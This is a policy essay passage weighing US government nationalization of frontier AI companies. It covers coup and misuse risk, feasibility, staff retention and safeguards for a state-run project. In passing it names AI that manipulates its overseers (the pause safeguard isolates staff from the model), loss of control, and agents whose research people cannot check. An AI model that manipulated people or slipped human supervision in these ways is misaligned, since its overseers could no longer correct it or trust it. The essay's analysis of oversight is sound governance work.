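Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in 2024. In "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, will determine who wins wars. He finds it plausible that the head of a private company could then "literally coup the US government". Employees could not stop the coup by refusing to help, because AI would already be doing most of their work. He compares leaving superintelligence to private companies with giving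 Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that a government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028, whether people like it or not. He doesn't think it has to involve literal nationalization. The companies might work for the Defense Department as Boeing does, or "voluntarily" merge into a joint project. So his essay is closer to a case for soft nationalization than for seizure.

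Ackerman wants nationalization. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic, because it would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same thresholds, so the standard is not unique to Anthropic. His more important complaint is that outsiders cannot see inside the companies, so they cannot tell whether the companies' warnings are sincere or meant to raise the value of their shares.

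That doubt is reasonable, but it weakens his own case. If the warnings are mostly sales talk, the companies do not have a weapon of mass destruction, and the remedy would be to prosecute them for fraud.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a more cautious version of the argument, which does not depend on whether a chief executive would attempt a coup. It compares private companies with national governments and with a US-led partnership of allied countries. It argues that once AI is advanced enough, a private company would be making decisions for humanity as a whole without any process that people widely accept as fair. It also argues that companies are less secure than states and that much of the risk they take falls on other people.

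One objection is that no AI company yet has power that rivals the state's. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's restrictions, which a company that powerful could have ignored. Supporters of a takeover can reply that a government has to act before a company becomes that powerful, because it could not act afterwards. This is a fair point, but it means taking a company from its owners because of a forecast about what they will be able to do.

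The argument also depends on a different danger from the safety argument, which is about a model that does not do what anyone wants. Holt could use a model to seize power only if it reliably did what she wanted. Better safety research would reduce the danger of a disobedient model but might increase the danger of a coup, so a government that took over Vantry to prevent a coup could not hand it back just because engineers had made the model obedient.

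The third premise is the weakest. A law could limit what any one person can do with a powerful model while leaving the company in private hands. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) recommend rules on who inside a company may use its most advanced systems, a board to oversee that use, and confidential reports to government. They worry that a company could use AI internally to gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed. They add that many of these concerns would remain if the government soft-nationalized the companies, because somebody would still control systems that the public could not see.

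A government could also take control of the technology without taking a company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that if a government project used nearly all the available computing power, private companies could no longer train frontier models. Their owners would keep their shares, but the shares would lose much of their value.

### The public-benefit argument

1. The leading AI companies are valuable to the public.
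2. They may turn out to be unable to survive as private businesses.
3. If they fail, public ownership would preserve more of their value than letting them close or be sold.

Conclusion: the government should take them over if they fail.

The security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They observe that models cost a great deal to train and become outdated within months, while competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors lose patience, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each company into a national laboratory that develops the models and something like a public water or electricity utility that runs the computers. Congress would oversee the research. Publicly owned models would carry no advertising, and the laboratory could stop trying to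 build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

Schneier and Sanders argue for a rescue and do not claim that there is an emergency. When Germany nationalized its gas importers, families and factories risked losing their heat and power. By contrast, Schneier and Sanders expect that many people would be disappointed if OpenAI closed. The government would have time to pass an ordinary law and negotiate with creditors, and the owners of a bankrupt company might be glad to sell. Their argument would not justify taking a solvent company from owners who wanted to keep it.

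Investors have not lost patience so far. Anthropic completed the largest share sale on record in November 2026, three months after the essay appeared. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) agrees that the companies are commercially fragile because they depend heavily on investors' confidence, but says another firm would probably buy one that failed. If so, the public would keep the product without paying for the company. Schneier and Sanders would answer that the buyer would have the same commercial motives as the old owners.

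If the best models are nearly interchangeable, as Schneier and Sanders say, the public would lose little when one company failed. The research staff are hard to replace, yet the proposal would cut the highest salaries to civil service levels and let anyone who objects leave. Britain bought Power Jets in 1944 and lost Frank Whittle and many of his engineers within two years, although they weren't being offered fortunes elsewhere.

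### The danger of government control

The most serious objection to all three arguments is that a superintelligence would be at least as dangerous under a president, who already commands the army, as under Holt. At present several companies compete to build the best models, and the government can restrain any of them. After a takeover, a few officials would control the models as well as the army, the police and the tax authorities, and no outside body could stop them quickly.

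Aschenbrenner replies that American institutions have restrained the government's power for centuries. He says the military could already kill or subdue the population but doesn't, partly because generals refuse illegal orders. But he also says that a company head could stage a coup without employees because AI would have replaced them. The same is true of a president. A coup has always needed thousands of people to cooperate, and a government that could replace them with obedient AI would no longer be restrained by their refusal.

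The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes it easy to imagine how the government could misuse a company it had taken over. If officials had owned Anthropic, no contract would have limited mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and no outside supplier could have refused their demands. Its executives would also have been public employees and might never have criticized the government.

Adam Thierer raises a wider set of objections in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both full government ownership and government shareholdings because either would lead officials to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He also expects less competition and innovation, and sees a threat to free speech. He suggests using broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone instead.

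Thierer's economic objection carries little weight against the safety argument, since people who fear the next model would welcome a delay. His point about speech is stronger. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and a government that owned the most popular one could adjust its answers before an election. A private owner could do the same, but its users could switch to a competitor, and there might be no competitors left after a full takeover.

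### Whether the government would race

A government might also take the company over and then develop AI faster. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a US commission on relations with China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". In September 2026, Altman and Amodei asked for a slower pace, and Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. If his government had owned the companies that month, they would probably have sped up.

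*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares several possible futures for AI. Barnett and Scher's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to frontier development. The paper rates two futures that fall short of a halt as follows.

| Risk | Private companies, light regulation | US government project |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
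| Misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors | High | Low |
| War between great powers | Medium | High |
| Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in | Medium | High |

On these ratings, a government project would keep dangerous models away from terrorists but would do nothing about the main fear behind the safety argument. The ratings are two researchers' judgments, not measurements. They also assume the government races to dominate the world, so they do not apply to a government that took over the companies to slow them down.

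The one advantage of controlling all the American companies is that a government could pause them for several months and worry only about China. A company that pauses alone can lose its place to an American competitor within months. WPXI reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. But a government could get most of the same benefit by ordering every company to pause at once, which is roughly what Altman and Amodei have been asking for.

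If the United States and China could not agree on limits after nationalization, the race between companies would become a race between nuclear-armed states. Wasil and colleagues, who expect nationalization, warn that such a race could leave scientists too little time to make the technology safe.

### Courts and voters in an emergency

Defenders of a takeover can answer that a government, unlike Holt, has to obey courts and face elections. This is a good answer in normal times, because Anthropic's ordinary shareholders cannot choose most of its directors and the public has no vote in the company.

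Both checks may be too slow in an emergency. Even the steel seizure case, which was decided unusually fast, took almost two months, and Montgomery Ward's owners never got a final ruling. In the crisis that Wasil and colleagues describe, people could lose control of a model within days. A court that ruled after two months could order officials to return Vantry's building, but it could not undo what they had done with the model.

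Judges also tend to defer to the government when it cites national security, as they did over Regulation 18B and over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. The Belmarsh judges were more willing to intervene, but they ruled three years after Parliament passed the law.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in that month's elections. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the new majorities do not take office until January 2027, and the president who would control a seized company stays until January 2029. He cannot run again, so he would not face voters over how he used the company.

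Voters also cannot judge a project they do not know about. Aschenbrenner mentions that Congress and even the vice president were unaware of the Manhattan Project. He would prefer the Senate to confirm the leading officials of an AI project. Confirmation would help at the start, but senators could not easily remove someone they had confirmed.

Courts and elections are a reason to trust a government over the long run, but not much of one during the first months of a takeover, when it would be making the most important decisions. Rules written in advance by Congress, such as automatic expiry dates and outside inspectors, could help, but nobody has tested them on an AI company.

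### An illustration with numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much the case for a takeover depends on the risk of misuse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Vantry causes a catastrophe if Holt stays in charge, and a 3% chance if the government takes over. Government control also adds a risk that officials misuse the model, with equally bad results. For simplicity, assume that at most one of these disasters can happen, so the chances can be added.

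If a takeover adds a 1% risk of misuse, the total risk under the government is 4%, which is lower than the 5% risk without a takeover. If it adds 3%, the total is 6%, and the takeover makes the world more dangerous. A takeover makes the world safer only if it adds less than 2 percentage points of misuse risk, the amount by which it is expected to reduce the risk of accidents.

| Assumption | Risk under Holt | Risk under the government | Safer choice |
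|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse adds 1% | 5% | 3% + 1% = 4% | Government |
| Misuse adds 3% | 5% | 3% + 3% = 6% | Holt |
| Misuse adds 3%, but is only half as bad | 5% | 3% + 1.5% = 4.5% | Government |
| Misuse adds 1%, and the government races | 5% | 5% + 1% = 6% | Holt |

The third row is for people who think a dictatorship would be terrible but humanity might recover from it, so they count each percentage point of misuse risk as half a point of extinction risk. The last row shows the case where a racing government would be as accident-prone as the company, which fits the equal ratings that Barnett and Scher give for loss of control. In that case, any misuse risk would make the takeover a mistake.

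All of these numbers are uncertain, but the risk of government misuse is the least known. People inside the companies have published guesses about the danger of AI in general. Hubinger's is above 10%, and Common Dreams cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. These guesses cover the whole industry, so they do not show how much of the danger would come from one company. Barnett and Scher describe the risk of misuse by a government that owned frontier AI only as "high". No government has ever owned such a company, and the risk would depend on who was in office, so it could change after an election.

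A government that is unsure whether the misuse risk is 1% or 3% cannot know whether a takeover would help. It also has a third choice that the table leaves out, a temporary order to stop. If the order cut Vantry's own risk from 5% to 3.5% without giving officials the model, it would be better than the takeover in every row. A supporter of seizure would have to show that the order would reduce the risk by less than 1.5 percentage points, which is again the third premise of the safety argument.

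## Would taking over an AI company work?

A government could probably take over an AI company and stop its work, but keeping the company among the world's best would be much harder. Whether a takeover would work therefore depends on its aim. Officials might want to stop a project, by preventing anyone from training or using a model. They might want to secure it, by keeping the weights and secrets from thieves and rival states while the company carries on. Or they might want to run it, by using its models and developing better ones for the state.

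### What officials would have to control

| What the company has | Could officials hold it? | Could someone copy it or move it abroad? | Value without willing staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, but perhaps not every copy | Yes, easily | High at first, then falling within months |
| Computers and data centres | Yes | Very hard to move | High, if other engineers can operate them |
| Code, training data and records | Yes | Yes, easily | Limited, because outsiders would struggle to use them |
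| Know-how | No | It moves with the people who have it | None |
| Staff | No, though officials could offer them jobs | Many could join a rival | An unwilling researcher may contribute little |

A copy of the weights would be useful immediately, but not for long. jhallard expects a model that officials obtained to fall behind other companies' models within about three months. Within a year, it might be no better than what hobbyists can run at home. The model would also keep any limits the company trained into it. In jhallard's invented scenario, the Pentagon gets the latest Claude and finds that it refuses any task that appears to serve autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Outside engineers could probably retrain it, but they might make it less capable or less safe.

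Data centres are much harder to hide or move. According to Redwood Research, a leading company would have to take millions of chips with it to leave the United States, whereas smugglers usually handle a few thousand at a time. jhallard thinks another company could be using seized computers within weeks, if it knew how to operate them. But officials would soon need newer chips, and Anthropic depends on a manufacturer in Taiwan for those, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

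Outsiders could learn less from a company's code and records than they might expect. jhallard describes training a leading model as partly luck, because researchers make large bets under time pressure and experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody can explain. American chemists had a similar problem when they tried to make drugs from confiscated German patents. Even hiring the right people may not be enough. Meta recruited top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it still had not caught up when jhallard was writing in early 2026.

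### Whether the staff would stay

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in the fall of 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. jhallard thinks a handful of specialists separate a leading company from an average one, so a takeover could fail even if nearly everyone stayed.

In jhallard's scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove the model's refusals. Nobody goes on strike, but employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Over a month, three or four senior researchers leave, and the company has to reorganize the teams that depended on them. This is a thought experiment by someone who knows such companies, but Britain did lose Frank Whittle and many of his engineers after it took over Power Jets.

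The government could try to keep researchers by paying them more. jhallard doubts this would keep the most important ones, because a surprising number of them already have more than $10 million and care more about the purpose of the work. Higher pay should work better with everyone else. Officials could also require security clearances for the most advanced research, and approve them faster at companies they favored. A researcher who wanted to do that work would then have fewer places to go. But clearances would stop colleagues from sharing what they know, and foreign researchers who feared for their visas might leave the country.

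Whether employees stayed would probably also depend on why the government took over the company. Many leading physicists joined the Manhattan Project partly because they feared a German bomb. Anthropic's chief executive has asked for the government to have the power to halt development, so many of the company's employees might help officials shut down a dangerous model. They would have less reason to help with weapons that the company had refused to support.

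The staff may be losing their bargaining power anyway. jhallard compares a company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one that needs 15 executives and a largely automated research program. The second would resemble a defense contractor, which the government has decades of experience dealing with. Later in 2026, Pistillo and colleagues reported that AI agents were already doing much of the research at leading companies. If so, a government that seized the weights and computers would also get the agents that do much of the research. It would still need people who could tell when the agents were wrong. If those people had left, officials would have to trust the agents' work without being able to check it properly.

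### Bills, customers and rivals

Anyone who took over Anthropic would inherit its computing bills. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion even if it never uses their computers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Google and Amazon also own nonvoting shares in Anthropic, so they would have claims as investors as well as suppliers. SpaceXAI, a supplier and competitor, expects about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the promised capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

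Customers have made no such commitments and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A takeover that frightened them away would leave the government with the costs and little of the revenue. The company would not run out of money immediately, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

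jhallard expects investors to react sooner. On this account, the mere threat of a takeover would lower the value of every AI company, and a shortage of money would then force the government into a bailout. Government involvement does not always frighten investors, though. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, notes that Intel's shares quintupled after the government took a 10% stake. But that deal left Intel's owners in control, and losing control should worry investors far more.

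Foreign customers might also stop trusting a company that Washington controls. After the June restrictions, Fortune (2026) suggested that they could gradually move to products from their own countries, though it saw no real European alternative. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht proposes that middle powers build their own frontier AI together, but thinks no single country could pay for it and expects the United States to resist. The Cairo Review thinks Chinese models with published weights would likely benefit, because Washington can't switch them off. So far there is little sign that customers are leaving in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the quarter after the restrictions began, and thezvi attributes the slower growth mainly to the quality of its models. But that figure doesn't separate foreign customers from American ones, and the restrictions lasted less than three weeks.

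A seized company's American rivals would try to hire its staff and win its customers. Taking over every American developer would prevent that but would not affect Chinese companies, which are only months behind. jhallard finds it ironic that the government spends so much on chip export controls to protect the American lead and might then lose it by disrupting its own companies.

Seizing a company could keep its unreleased models out of circulation, but no government can recall a model whose weights are already public, because other people have copies. Developers around the world use the models that China's DeepSeek publishes, according to The Wire China.

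### How the aim changes the obstacles

| Obstacle | Stopping a project | Securing a project | Running a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff leave | Minor, if officials can find and shut down the systems | Serious, because they know the systems and the secrets | Severe |
| Investors and cloud providers make claims | Minor at first; the bills continue | Moderate | Severe |
| Foreign customers leave | Minor | Minor | Serious, because the state must replace the revenue |
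| Rivals continue | Severe, if they are building something equally dangerous | Moderate, because they may make the same discoveries | Severe |
| Similar models are already public | Severe, if they are equally dangerous | Severe for anything already published | Moderate, because customers have free alternatives |

Stopping a project requires the least cooperation from staff. If officials considered a training run at Vantry dangerous, they could order the cloud provider to disconnect the computers, even if every Vantry engineer had gone home. A few specialists could then guard the stored weights for days or weeks. Cloud providers may even prompt the government to act. Fortune cites media reports that Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Anthropic's Fable model and reported it to the White House, which led to the June restrictions. A long halt would be harder, because Vantry's bills would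 continue and its researchers would look for other jobs.

A government might be able to stop the training of new models just by controlling who can use chips in large numbers, without having to manage any researchers. Redwood Research points out that the chips in use are concentrated in data centres, where officials can easily monitor them. Controlling chips would be less effective against the use of stolen weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. It also would not reach data centres that a foreign government protects.

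Securing a project takes more cooperation, since soldiers guarding a building cannot prevent electronic theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND Corporation research suggesting that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined foreign state without government help. But the government can provide that help without taking over the company, and a takeover could make theft easier if it drove away the security engineers.

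A government that wanted to run the company would face every obstacle at once. jhallard's scenario ends with officials in full control of a company that is no longer at the frontier. That would be a failure for a government trying to beat China, but it might be acceptable to one that only wanted the company to slow down.

### Safeguards for a state-run project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should take direct control of AI development, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does. The table adds four more from emergency law.

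| Safeguard | Risk it answers |
|---|---|
| Urgent reporting channels and protection for employees who object | Leaders learn of a danger too late |
| A right for any technical employee to pause a training run | An accident happens while managers deliberate |
| A civilian board of experts with binding powers | Officials press ahead with an unsafe model |
| Independent auditors and a separate team that estimates the risk | The project's managers overstate its safety |
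| A separate unit for foreign intelligence and crisis planning | The project races against a rival that is not close, or has no plan for a theft or a coup |
| Research on ways to verify a treaty | Countries cannot agree to slow down because they cannot check on each other |
| Limits on automated research | AI progresses faster than people can supervise it |
| An expiry date | A temporary emergency becomes permanent |
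| Court review | Officials exceed their powers or exaggerate the emergency |
| An independent trustee | Politicians use the company for their own purposes |
| A duty to return the property | A requisition turns into a confiscation |

The pause procedure is the most detailed. An engineer who thinks a training run has become dangerous tells a designated colleague, who stops it. That colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model has learned to manipulate people. The engineer must then justify the pause, perhaps within an hour, and a longer pause needs approval from more senior people. If they cannot resolve the problem, the board decides. Toyota similarly lets any assembly-line worker stop production.

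Before the project trains a large model, uses it internally or gives it more access, its engineers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that the step was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to prove this for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so following the rules would probably mean long delays. A president who had taken over the companies to win a race would be tempted to ignore the board, so the proposal has Congress establish the board's powers by law.

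The paper recommends planning for a coup inside the project, but it offers no solution to the problem of concentrated power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests sharing control among allied countries, because a project with several decision-makers would be harder to misuse and might alarm other states less than a purely national one. Emergency-law safeguards also limit what officials can do, but each has a weakness.

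An expiry date does little to limit a takeover if officials can renew their own powers. Germany put six-month limits on its trusteeship over Rosneft's subsidiaries, then kept renewing it for more than three years. A better rule would end the takeover unless Congress voted to extend it. Court review would have to be faster than it was in the steel seizure case.

A trustee should answer to a court, as the administrator of Nexperia's shares does, and not to a minister. At Anthropic, the trustee would also need the special voting rights of the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

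A government can easily return a seized building, but officials who took over an AI company could copy its model weights before they left. A law could require them to record every copy and let outside inspectors watch the deletion. Inspectors could not rule out a hidden copy, so the law should also punish anyone who kept one.

### Whether soft nationalization is enough

Many analysts think the government can get what it wants without seizing anything. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization usually begins with shareholdings, government purchases, export controls and access to computing power, and that by this definition it has already begun. The Cairo Review expects the government to increase its control in stages. Officials would first demand information about models and data centres, then attach conditions to training and release.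 Later they would bring the models into classified work and direct how companies use some of their computers, with outright nationalization as the last stage.

This has held up well as a prediction, since every known American measure against an AI company in 2026 stopped short of a takeover. CoinGape reports that leading companies also signed a voluntary agreement at the end of September on internal controls, outside audits and security.

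Soft nationalization also avoids most of the practical obstacles. The staff keep their employer, the investors keep their shares and the company pays its own bills. It looks clearly better than a takeover for securing a project, because the people who understand the systems are more likely to stay. It can also be enough to stop a project if the company obeys, but officials might still have to enter the data centre if the company refused.

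The Wire China warns that a government with shares in an AI company may hesitate to enforce safety or competition rules against it, and may feel obliged to rescue it. Kalash would put the shares in a separate public fund with limited voting rights and rule out bailouts of unprofitable companies. This would reduce the conflict of interest but also give the government less control, so owning shares could not replace a power to stop dangerous work.

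jhallard thinks the government may eventually gain control simply by waiting. As companies automate their research, power moves from the researchers to a few executives, whom officials can pressure much more easily. The state could then direct a company without causing the departures that make a takeover so risky today. Fewer employees would also be in a position to refuse an unlawful order.

Most of the safeguards in the table also don't apply to informal control. An owner can challenge a seizure in court and demand payment. But when the NSA reportedly asked two companies to pause their cryptography research, there was no known order for a judge to review and no expiry date. Congress could partly fix this by requiring officials to put such requests in writing, with an expiry date and a quick way for the company to contest them.
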